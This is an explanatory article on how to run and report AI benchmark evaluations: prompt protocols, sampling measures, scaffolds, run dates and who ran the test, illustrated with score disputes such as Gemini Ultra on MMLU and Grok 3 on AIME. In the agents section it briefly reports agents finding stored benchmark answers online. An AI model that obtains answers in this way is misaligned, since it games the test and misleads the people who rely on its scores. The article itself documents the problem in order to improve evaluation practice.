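# Reporting AI Evaluation Results: Protocol, Uncertainty, Run Date and Independent Verification

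## What a benchmark score means and what a report must state

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, together with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers and companies run AI models on benchmarks to find out what the models can do, and they usually summarize the result as one number, most often the percentage of items a model got right. Some benchmarks resemble exams in science or mathematics, while in others the model must fix a fault in a piece of software.

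A benchmark score represents an ability that nobody can measure directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and treated each one as a task and a metric that together represent such an ability. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give a short answer to each problem, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the stored one.

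Developers use these scores to look for safety problems before they release a model, and researchers base scientific claims on them. Buyers also use them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has agreed to support evaluation for USAi, a platform through which federal agencies obtain AI, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science*. In Europe, the code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible and to remain valid outside the test. Yet in January 2026, NIST wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for running and reporting these tests "are only beginning to emerge".

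### From a question to a score

GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each, is among the simplest benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks on models from many developers, describes each stage of running it in *Why benchmarking is hard*. The evaluator first makes a prompt by putting the question and its four options into a template, which is fixed text containing instructions such as how to format the answer. The evaluator's software sends the prompt to the model, usually over the internet to a company that hosts it, along with settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. The software then searches the model's response for a letter from A to D, compares the letter with the answer key and marks the item right or wrong. The score is the number of right answers divided by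 198.

Running a benchmark requires choices at every stage. Epoch AI compared four public programs for running these 198 questions. Two of the four prompt templates tell the model to think step by step, and the default temperature ranges from 0 to 1. During scoring, a search pattern that is too strict will miss a correct answer in an unexpected format. When Epoch AI sent the questions to the same models through different hosting companies, some companies returned empty or cut-off replies, which lowered the scores for reasons unrelated to the models' knowledge of science.

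Tests that aren't multiple choice need other grading methods. For coding tasks, the software usually runs the model's code against automatic checks. For some open questions, a second language model grades the answer, and the choice of that model can also change the score.

The evaluation protocol consists of the items, prompts, settings, tools, number of attempts and scoring. A harness is the software that carries out the protocol by sending the items to the model and recording the scores. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes an older case in which different harnesses produced published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the same model, LLaMA 65B, on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

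Gaps that large are probably rarer now on simple tests. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for a more recent model, gpt-oss, on GPQA-Diamond, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Scores varied about as much when it repeated a single set-up unchanged. Even so, a score measures one model under one set of conditions.

### An invented claim about Model A

Take an invented sentence of the kind that appears in announcements and news stories: "Model A scores 85.9% on a 198-question science test." Model A answered 170 of the 198 questions correctly. Model B, also invented, took the same test and answered 160 correctly, or 80.8%. (The length of the test comes from GPQA-Diamond. By May 2026 the real one had stopped being much use for ranking the best models: Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes it as clearly saturated, meaning that top scores sit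 too close together to tell the models apart.)

Suppose a report states only that Model A scored higher than Model B on a science benchmark. Model A may be better at science, but the reader does not know how the evaluator prompted the models, how uncertain the scores are, which versions the evaluator tested and when, or who the evaluator was. Any one of these could change the conclusion that Model A is better.

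The ten-question gap might come from the prompting. Suppose Model A wrote out its reasoning before each answer while Model B had to reply with a single letter. Model B might score as well as Model A if it had the same instructions. Or perhaps Model A could search the web, where it might have found the answers.

With only 198 questions, the score is uncertain. A different set of 198 similar questions would have produced a somewhat different count, and the same set might do so on another day. If the count often varies by ten questions, readers have little reason to rank Model A above Model B. This variation is usually reported as a standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the average over many repetitions.

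The model's name may not identify which version the evaluator tested. A product name can cover several versions over time, while a snapshot is one fixed, named version. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) found results for what looked like one model under the labels "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4". Only "gpt-4-0613" identifies a particular snapshot. If Model A's developer has since released a different version under the same name, the 85.9% score describes a version that the reader may no longer be able to use.

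Names can also mislead when products with different names share one underlying model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two such products, with stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. Mythos's score on biology questions might not hold for Fable if the safeguards lead Fable to refuse some of the questions.

The run date, the day or days on which the evaluator ran the test, matters because a service can change while its name stays the same. *EPC* (2026), a protocol for measuring the preferences of models that judge other models' work, reports measurements from May 27 to June 27, 2026, including one result for GPT-4o that reversed within four weeks. The GPT-4o measurements went through outside gateways, so a gateway rather than the model may have caused the reversal. Either way, a reader with only the publication date could not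 have known which result applied.

A report must also state who ran the test. The model's developer runs a first-party evaluation, and another organisation runs a third-party evaluation. A developer gains from a high score and can choose which results to publish. If Model A's developer spent weeks finding the best prompt and an outside group tested Model B with a standard one, the gap between their scores may partly reflect the difference in effort.

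That makes it worth asking who ran the test, but it is a poor reason to assume that the developer's figure is wrong. Epoch AI compared published GPQA-Diamond scores for eight developers' models with its own results, and no pair differed by more than 2.8 percentage points. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, for example, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. The comparison covers one model per developer and a single, easily repeated test, so it is limited evidence about harder cases.

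### What the report would have to add

The missing facts about Model A would fit in a short paragraph. Epoch AI describes its prompting for GPQA-Diamond in one sentence: the provider's default temperature, no solved examples, no system prompt, and reasoning written out before the answer. With those details, a reader can tell whether another score came from similar conditions.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published a guide for outside evaluators called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It says evaluators should also record the model version, the company that served the model, the prompt templates, the settings, the scoring rules and the exact version of the test code. They should state the uncertainty of the result and whether the model's safeguards were on. Without these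 details, it may be impossible to interpret the records or repeat the run later.

Batzner and colleagues started instead from a common file format for results from many sources and arrived at much the same list. Their format can also record the evaluator's relationship to the developer and the time of each result. It marks unknown settings as missing so that nobody mistakes them for default values. Published reporting standards add further items.

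A report should also give raw counts. A count such as "170 of 198" shows the size of the test, lets readers check the percentage, and can reveal that the evaluator left out some items, which a percentage alone would hide. For example, when OpenAI evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, it ran only 477 of the 500 problems because of trouble with the computing set-up.

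### Three claims from one score

Even with all of this on record, people may use the 85.9% to support three different claims:

- Model A answered 170 of these 198 questions correctly under the stated conditions.
- Model A would answer about 86% of similar science questions correctly.
- Model A can do real scientific work, or help people do it.

The claim about these 198 questions needs the least support, because it is true if the records are accurate and the scoring worked. It is also of little interest by itself, since hardly anyone cares about those particular questions.

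NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Evaluators often report one figure and may leave unclear which they mean. How well benchmark accuracy estimates generalized accuracy depends on how the benchmark's makers picked the items. Bean and colleagues point out that the items are in effect a sample from a much larger set of possible ones, and that the sample can be unrepresentative. Their example is AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Its questions use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score would not predict how well a model handles problems with larger numbers.

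A set of science questions could also lean towards one branch of chemistry, or towards facts that are easy to look up. If the questions or their answers were in Model A's training data, which researchers call contamination, Model A would still have answered 170 correctly, but that figure would be a poor guide to how well it answers questions it has never seen.

The claim about real work is usually the one a buyer cares about, and it is the hardest to support with a test score. It depends on construct validity, which is whether the test measures the ability it is meant to measure, and external validity, which is whether the results hold under the conditions in which people will use the model. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues used complete real-world tasks.

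Software gives a fairly clear example of the gap. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examines code changes that AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, where automatic checks decide whether a repair counts. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of the software projects to review 296 of these changes as they would in ordinary work. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the checks. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' own strictness. They accepted only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had already adopted.

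METR's result counts against reading a 60% score on the benchmark as "this agent can resolve 60% of real issues", but METR cautions that it does not establish that the agents were incapable of acceptable work. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise the work after a first review, and better prompting might have fixed many of the complaints about style. The newest model in the study dates from late 2025.

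The gap can be much wider when people are part of the task. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what they would do about it. Given the full scenarios without a human user, the three language models tested named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than a control group who used whatever they would normally use at home. Exam scores were a poor predictor of how well people did with the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about the relevant conditions while the people using it scored below 20% on the scenario.

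The models in that trial (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and the participants were not actually ill, so the size of the gap may well differ with current systems. The gap came more from the conversation than from medical knowledge. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Exam questions normally include all of it, but a scientist who brings Model A a half-formed problem may leave out just as much as those users did. To support the claim about real work, an evaluator would have to test the model with scientists using it.

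## Prompts, solved examples and written-out reasoning

Even the narrowest claim about Model A, that it answered 170 of 198 questions correctly, holds only for the way the evaluator asked the questions. Seemingly minor choices about how to ask them were the main issue in two well-known disputes over model scores, about Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 and xAI's Grok 3 in 2025.

### The choices in a question-and-answer test

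An evaluator can include solved questions in the prompt before the one the model has to answer. This is called few-shot prompting, and "5-shot" means five solved questions. Zero-shot prompting includes none. The solved questions mainly show the model what form the answer should take, but their number and layout can also change the score.

The evaluator also decides how much the model may write before it answers. The prompt can ask for a bare letter or for a chain of thought, which is reasoning written out before the answer. Many recent models have a reasoning mode that produces this text whether or not the prompt asks for it, and some have a setting for how much effort to spend. That setting can change the score a great deal. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) ran more than 50 models on new mathematics competitions. On the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, a US school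 competition, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 48.3% at low effort, 76.7% at medium and 86.7% at high.

"o3-mini scored 77% on AIME" is incomplete without the effort level. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited academic papers that evaluate language models and found that only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models even stated whether reasoning was on or off.

Other settings include the prompt template and the temperature, which controls randomness. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable next word, which is called greedy decoding. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that repeated runs can still differ at zero, for example because of how a hosting company groups requests on its computers.

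Finally, the software has to find the answer in the response, and a search that is too strict will miss some correct answers. To avoid this, Balunovic and colleagues check each answer twice, once with a program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions and once with a second language model. When the two disagree, a person reads the response. On a 30-problem test, a single marking error changes the score by 3.3 percentage points, so the extra work is probably worth it.

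### One attempt or many

An evaluator who lets the model try each item several times has to turn the attempts into one score. Three measures are common:

- Single-attempt accuracy, written pass@1, is the share of attempts that are correct. Evaluators often average several attempts per item, which steadies the figure but does not tend to raise it.
- Pass@k is the share of items for which at least one of k attempts is correct.
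- A majority vote over k samples, written maj@k or cons@k, takes the most common of the k final answers and marks only that one.

Suppose Model A solves an item 60% of the time. Three independent attempts all fail with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, so pass@3 is 93.6%. A majority vote over three attempts is correct if all three succeed (0.6³ = 0.216) or exactly two do (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), which gives 64.8%. The same model therefore scores 60%, 64.8% or 93.6% on the same item, depending on the measure. With 64 attempts, more than half would be correct about 93% of the time.

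Voting does not always help. On an item that the model solves 40% of the time, pass@3 rises to 78.4%, but the chance of at least two correct answers in three falls to 35.2%. In practice, voting often does better than 35.2% because wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so the right one can win with fewer than half the votes.

A reader cannot calculate pass@3 from average single-attempt accuracy alone. If Model A has an independent 60% chance of solving each item on every attempt, its pass@3 is 93.6%. If it always solves 60% of the items and never solves the rest, its pass@3 is 60%. Its single-attempt accuracy is 60% in both cases.

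The appropriate measure depends on the use. Pass@k is suitable when something can identify the successful attempt, as automatic checks can for some computer programs. Someone who gets three different answers to a chemistry question usually has no such check. A majority vote needs no answer key, but it takes k times as much computation as a single attempt and works only if the software can tell when two answers are the same.

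The notation is easy to misread because "64 samples" could mean either an average over 64 attempts (pass@1) or a vote among them (cons@64). Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) note in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used 64 runs to report pass@1.

### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4 on MMLU

In December 2023 Google announced that Gemini Ultra had scored 90.04% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The model's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), called it the first to reach human-expert performance, which MMLU's creators put at 89.8%. The report gave the previous best result as 86.4%, the score OpenAI had published for GPT-4.

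OpenAI's 86.4% came from 5-shot prompting. For Google's 90.04%, Gemini Ultra wrote 32 chains of thought for each question. If enough of them reached the same answer, the software used it. Otherwise, it discarded them and used the model's most probable answer without any chain of thought. Google set the required level of agreement using separate validation questions.

Google also reported results for both models under matched protocols:

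| Protocol on MMLU | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Most probable answer, no chain of thought | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| 32 chains of thought | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| 32 chains of thought if they agree, otherwise the most probable answer | 90.0% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 is ahead in the first three rows, although the 0.2-point gap in the second is too small to mean much. Gemini Ultra leads and passes the human-expert figure only under the procedure Google used for its headline result. Falling back on the most probable answer added five points to Gemini Ultra's score and nothing to GPT-4's.

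None of this makes the 90.04% false. Google described the procedure, applied it to GPT-4 as well, and printed the 5-shot scores in the same table. Google's model led GPT-4 by 2.7 points when both used that procedure, while comparing 90.04% with 86.4% gives a lead of 3.6 points. The first two rows were more relevant to a customer who planned to ask each question once.

Elsewhere in *Gemini*, Google claimed an improvement of more than five points over the best earlier result on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images. It was comparing Gemini Ultra's 62.4%, from a majority vote over 32 samples, with the 56.8% that GPT-4's vision model scored with one attempt. With one attempt each, Gemini Ultra still led, but by 2.6 points (59.4% to 56.8%).

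A report can also describe a comparison incorrectly. The Gemini report's text compares Gemini Ultra's 94.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, with an earlier 92% obtained "with the same prompting technique". But its table lists a majority vote over 32 samples for Gemini Ultra, and extra training plus five solved examples for GPT-4.

### Grok 3 and the vote over 64 answers

xAI announced Grok 3 in February 2025, a week after the release of that year's AIME problems. According to xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), the model scored 93.3% on them "with our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)", that is, by a vote over 64 answers. The announcement included charts comparing Grok 3 with other companies' models.

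An OpenAI employee objected that o3-mini's score in the comparison, about 86.7% at high effort, was for single attempts. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives single-attempt scores from xAI's own chart of 77.3% for Grok 3 and 82% for the smaller Grok 3 mini, both below o3-mini's. Voting across 64 attempts raised the two Grok models' scores to 93.3% and 90.8%.

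Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that the company had followed OpenAI's own practice. OpenAI had mixed the two measures in a chart, but Data Phoenix points out that it did so to show that o3-mini with one attempt beat its older model o1 even when o1 had 64 votes. An unequal comparison can support a conclusion if the winner was at a disadvantage, but in xAI's chart the winner had the advantage.

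Balunovic and colleagues, who are outside evaluators, measured single-attempt accuracy by averaging four attempts per problem, using the settings each developer recommended. On AIME 2025, o3-mini at high effort scored 86.7% and Grok 3 mini scored 81.7%, almost exactly xAI's own figure for Grok 3 mini. On the February 2025 HMMT, another 30-problem competition, Grok 3 mini led by 74.2% to 67.5%. Each score had a margin of error of six to eight points, so neither result settles which model was better at mathematics. The evaluators list no score for the full Grok 3.

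xAI also had better evidence than the chart that caused the argument. DeepLearning.AI's article *Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that Grok 3 mini in its usual mode beat o3-mini at high effort on AIME 2024, on GPQA and on a coding test. The matched figures undercut xAI's claim to lead on AIME 2025, but they don't show that Grok 3 was a weak model.

Later products have made it harder to separate a model from the way it is used. Grok 4 Heavy, which xAI released the following summer, runs several agents in parallel and compares their results, according to Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*. It is fair to include these multiple attempts in Heavy's score because anyone who pays for Heavy gets them as part of the product, but the score still needs its own label. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* gives three results on that 2,500-question academic test: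 25.4% for Grok 4 alone, 38.6% with tools and 44.4% for Heavy.

Developers still take rivals' scores from various sources. A footnote on xAI's August 2026 launch page, quoted in Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest*, describes the rivals' scores as the best "self-reported or publicly available results". Using the best available score avoids understating a competitor's performance, but it doesn't ensure that all the models were tested under the same protocol.

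### Experiments on prompt wording

In both disputes the protocols differed in obvious ways. Researchers have also studied what happens when only the wording of the instruction changes. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) ran the largest experiment described here, in *State of What Art?*, testing 20 models on 39 tasks from three benchmarks. They had a language model paraphrase the original instructions, and a person removed the paraphrases that changed the meaning, leaving about 240 versions per task in one benchmark and 175 in another. The third came with 7 to 12 versions per task, handwritten by other researchers. They ran each version on 100 items, for a total of about 6.5 million instances, where an instance is one model answering one item under one wording.

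Rankings often depended on the wording. In 15 of the 25 tasks with automatic paraphrases, at least one pair of wordings produced rankings that mostly disagreed. On one task, the model T0pp came first under one wording and ninth under another. Changing a single word in an instruction, from a word that "excludes" a letter to a word that "lacks" it, lowered Flan-T5-large's score by 28 points on average and raised the larger Flan-T5-XL's by 46.

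These figures are a poor guide to current systems because 16 of the 20 models were open models with at most 15 billion parameters, and many of the tasks were small word puzzles. The other four models, all from OpenAI, were included only in a smaller test, where they were also sensitive to changes in the prompt. When asked which of two words was longer, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 4% without quotation marks around the words and 70% with them.

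Scoring may explain part of the effect of prompt wording. Mizrahi and colleagues used exact matching on two of the three benchmarks and acknowledged that it was "somewhat strict". If a new wording leads a model to phrase a correct answer differently, exact matching counts the answer as wrong, and the lower score looks like a drop in ability.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation in *Flaw or Artifact?* with seven models, six benchmarks and 12 prompt templates. They scored the models once with conventional automatic rules and once with a language model that judged whether each response meant the same as the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the small model Gemma-2 scored from 25% to 90% under the rules, with a standard deviation of 28 points across the templates. With the language model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point.

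The rankings also became more stable. For four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between the rankings from different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means identical rankings. On a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based scorer that could recognise equivalent expressions gave rankings as stable as the language-model judge's.

Wording may still matter. For the multiple-choice tests, the conventional method compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the options, without using a written answer. Switching to the judge therefore changed both the model's task and how the researchers marked it. On GPQA-Diamond, the correlation for the same four models rose only to 0.50.

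Hua and colleagues also had people mark Gemma-2's answers to 50 GPQA-Diamond questions under all 12 templates. For 48% of the questions, Gemma-2 was right under some templates and wrong under others. It was probably guessing at many of these questions. Still, such changes can cancel out in the total, so a model can have a steady average without answering individual questions consistently.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Wording had large effects on small, older models under strict scoring, and much smaller effects when the scoring accepted correct answers in other forms. The small effect that Epoch AI found for gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond is consistent with this. If two prompts give a recent model scores 20 points apart on a simple test, the evaluator should probably first check the responses for a scoring fault.

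### Seeds, settings and hardware in mathematics tests

Reasoning models brought other sources of variation. Hochlehnert and colleagues examined how developers had tested 21 open reasoning models on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The developers used different test software, temperatures from 0 to 0.7, and from 1 to 64 runs per score.

To see how much such choices matter, the researchers tested nine small models, changing one setting at a time. The random seed, the number that starts the software's random choices, is unrelated to a model's ability, yet AIME 2024 scores varied by up to 15 points across 20 seeds. Changing the temperature also moved scores by up to 15 points. Changing top_p, which limits the choice of words to the most probable ones, moved them by up to 8.

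Scores for the same model with the same settings varied by up to 8 points across five computing clusters. One model scored 26.6% with both of two software packages, but another scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other. On a 30-problem test, that 4.5-point difference is little more than one problem, averaged over three runs.

This matters because developers had claimed improvements of about the same size. The developers of Open-RS, a set of models further trained from a small DeepSeek model, reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several mathematics tests. When Hochlehnert and colleagues tested all the models under one protocol with ten seeds, the DeepSeek model averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 and the three Open-RS models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. None of the differences was statistically significant. DeepScaleR, another model built on the same base, averaged 37.0%, and its improvement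 held up across benchmarks.

They recommend at least ten seeds for tests this small. Their models had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and solved about a third to a half of the AIME problems at best, so their scores could vary a lot by chance. Scores will vary less from run to run for a model that solves nearly all the problems.

The limit on how much a model may write can also lower its score, because a response that stops halfway usually contains no answer. How often responses reach the limit can vary by benchmark. *DoubtLess* (2026), a paper on making reasoning more efficient, reports that 13% of ordinary runs on AIME 2025 reached a limit of 32,000 tokens, or word fragments, compared with 0.3% on GPQA-Diamond.

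### The same prompt or the best prompt

People disagree about whether an evaluator comparing Model A with Model B should use the same prompt for both or look for the best prompt for each. The two methods measure different things.

Using the same prompt for every model takes little effort and leaves less room for favouritism, but the prompt isn't necessarily neutral. In the Flan-T5 example, the choice between "excludes" and "lacks" would have decided which model looked better. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions did worse without the chat format they had learned in training, while some models without that training may do better with no format. Giving both kinds only the bare question could therefore put the instruction-trained models at a disadvantage.

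Using the best prompt for each model is better for finding out what a model can do, as in a test for dangerous abilities, because a low score from a poor prompt would give false reassurance. However, the result depends on how hard the evaluator searched for a good prompt. If an evaluator tries fifty prompts on the same questions and reports the highest score, part of that score is due to luck.

Mizrahi and colleagues recommend that a developer building one application around a fixed prompt use the maximum score over many prompts, checked on fresh items, and that the maker of a general model use the average. These two scores can differ widely. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct-7b tied for first place on its best prompt with 74% but averaged 17% over all prompts. Mizrahi and colleagues also propose a combined score for products that have to cope with whatever users type. It multiplies the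 maximum by one minus the gap between the maximum and the average, so Falcon's would be 0.74 × (1 − 0.57), or about 0.32.

Under the 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the scoring rules and graders should always be the same for every model, but the prompts and settings may differ depending on what the evaluator wants to learn. This is sensible, because there can be a good reason to prompt two models differently but not to grade one more generously.

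The Network tells evaluators to tune prompts on different items from those used for the final score, to keep luck out of the result. It suggests starting with a split of two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, though it says the absolute number of tuning items matters more than the percentage. On a 198-question benchmark, this split would leave only about 40 to 60 questions for the final test. For a test as small as Model A's, it would often be better to tune on other questions of the same kind and keep all 198 for the final test.

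Balunovic and colleagues gave all models the same instructions within each competition, used the settings recommended by each model's developer, and did no further tuning. This gives each model reasonable conditions and avoids tuning some models more than others. It seems the best default for ordinary comparisons of recent models on short-answer questions. It is less suitable for finding the upper limit of what a model can do, which requires deliberate elicitation with similar effort for each model.

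### What a report must state about the protocol

Much of this fits in a small table. *DoubtLess* lists, for each benchmark, the number of problems, the number of runs per problem, the token limit and whether the answer is a letter, a number, an expression or a program. For a question-and-answer test, a reader needs the following:

- the full prompt, including any system prompt and solved examples
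- whether the prompt asked for written-out reasoning, whether the reasoning mode was on, and at what effort
- the temperature, top_p and limit on output length, and which tools the model had, if any
- the number of attempts per item, and whether the score is an average, pass@k or a vote
- how the software found and marked the answers, and how it treated refusals, cut-off responses and responses with no recognisable answer
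- how many prompts and settings the evaluator tried, on which items, and how it chose among them
- for every other model in the comparison, the same facts, or a note that the score comes from someone else's test

An adequate statement might read: "Model A answered 170 of 198 questions correctly. It had one attempt per question, no solved examples and no tools. We ran it with reasoning on at high effort, temperature 1.0, top_p 1.0 and a limit of 32,000 tokens. A program extracted the answer letter from each response, and a person read the four responses in which the program found none. Two of those had reached the token limit, and we counted them as wrong. We fixed the prompt, printed below, before the run and tried no others. We used the same prompt, settings and marking for Model B."

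## Agents: tools, scaffolds and computing budgets

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps. It might run a command, read the output, edit a file and run the command again. The model only produces text, so other software, called the scaffold, carries out each action, returns the result and decides when to stop. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes the scaffold as the prompts, tools and control logic around a model. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both coding products, are well-known scaffolds.

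The scaffold determines what the model sees and what it can do, so an agent's score belongs to the model and the scaffold together.

### One model, three scaffolds

CORE-Bench Hard asks an agent to reproduce the computations in published research papers. Late in 2025, Kapoor's group tested Claude Opus 4.5 on its 45 tasks with CORE-Agent, a scaffold written for this benchmark, and with a general-purpose one. Within days the researcher Nicholas Carlini told them that a scaffold using Claude Code did much better, and the group confirmed it, as Sayash Kapoor recounts in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The leaderboard's entries for *Claude Code*, *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* and *Claude Opus 4.5 High (November 2025)* give these figures:

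| Scaffold for Claude Opus 4.5 | Tasks solved | Score | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 35 of 45 | 77.8% | $87 |
| CORE-Agent | 19 of 45 | 42.2% | $169 |
| CORE-Agent, high reasoning | 19 of 45 | 42.2% | $153 |
| General-purpose | 15 of 45 | 33.3% | $127 |
| General-purpose, high reasoning | 14 of 45 | 31.1% | $112 |

The best run was also the cheapest. Its lead grew after the group corrected a few grading errors by hand, and they declared the benchmark solved on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard. The CORE-Agent score alone would have suggested that Opus 4.5 failed at most of this work. The older Opus 4.1 also scored 42.2% in Claude Code, so a table that mixed scaffolds could have shown no progress between the two models.

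A developer's own product doesn't always outperform other scaffolds. METR measures a model's time horizon, roughly the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) found that neither product beat METR's default scaffolds with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. One of those defaults is a simple loop in which the model acts, receives the result and repeats. CORE-Agent dates from 2024, so it may have been better suited to older models.

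Results from 2026 still show large gaps between scaffolds. On MBABench 2.0, a set of 101 tasks in which agents build financial models in spreadsheets, OpenAI's Astra passed 15.8% in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT, according to a results list in Snorkel AI's *Agents’ Last Exam*. Those rates correspond to 16 and 8 tasks. The two products may also run the model with different settings, so the scaffold may not explain all of the difference.

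Using the same scaffold for every model can still favour some models over others. Kapoor and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times across nine models and nine benchmarks. On Online Mind2Web, a test of website use, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, so using either scaffold alone would have favoured one company's models.

The exact version of a scaffold also matters, partly because scaffolds have bugs. One scaffold that came with TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, included test tasks among its solved examples. Kapoor and colleagues found this only after paying for the runs, and they threw out the results.

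### Tools, time limits and missing tasks

Tools can raise a score by letting the model do more, as they did for Grok 4 on Humanity's Last Exam. Internet access also lets an agent look up the answers. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, in which an agent located the stored answer online. Their version has only 33 tasks, so each looked-up answer adds three percentage points to a run. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that NIST's draft guidance treats internet access as an especially consequential choice because agents can look up answers.

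A report should state any limits on time, tokens or steps, and how the evaluator scored a run that reached one. Time limits are awkward because they make results depend partly on the hosting company's speed. Kapoor and colleagues, who ran tasks on hundreds of machines at once, warn that waiting for an overloaded service can distort timings. With a two-hour limit, such delays could turn a success into a failure.

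Reports should also describe retries, particularly when a different model does the retrying. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refuses some science questions as a safeguard, and customers can have an older model, Opus 4.8, answer those instead. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI measured 93.18% on GPQA-Diamond with this fallback and 55.56% when it counted refusals as failures. The higher score is for the two models together, and it may be the right one for a customer who will use both.

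Human help is easy to forget. If somebody restarts a stuck agent or answers its question, the score partly reflects that person's work.

Evaluators also leave tasks out, as OpenAI did when it ran 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Suppose an agent solves 334 of 477, or 70.0%. Its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%, depending on how many of the missing 23 it would solve. The November 2026 results table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* labels one computer-use score "offline set, partial". According to a more important footnote, each lab's scores on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, come from different tasks, so the table's 76.3% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 and 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber don't show which model is better.

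### Effort, tokens and money

An agent can use more computation by reasoning for longer, taking more steps or trying again. The benefit varies a lot between models. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's own figures, reports that Fable 5 rose from about 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at maximum on the hardest part of FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed near 5–6% at every setting. The gap between the two models was therefore about six points at low effort and about 25 at maximum.

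More effort can also improve results very little. Snorkel AI lists the scaffold, its version, the effort level and the cost for each entry in a 2026 test of code quality with 196 checkpoints. Under the strictest scoring, GPT-6 Astra in Codex passed 14.80% of them at medium effort, for $1.33 per checkpoint, and 16.33% at extra-high effort, for $3.87 per checkpoint. The extra-high run cost nearly three times as much and passed three more checkpoints. The two runs also used different versions of Codex, so the difference in results may not be due to effort alone.

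In 21 of 36 comparisons by Kapoor and colleagues, a higher reasoning setting gave an equal or lower score. But "high" meant only 4,096 reasoning tokens for the Anthropic models, which is few for a long task, so the result is weak evidence about the much larger budgets that agents now use. OpenAI does not publish the token budgets behind its settings. Readers can therefore learn little from the word "high" alone about how much computation a model used.

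The highest effort setting does not always give the best result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 originally listed the model's best result on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at "max" effort, but the company corrected this to "high" two days after publication.

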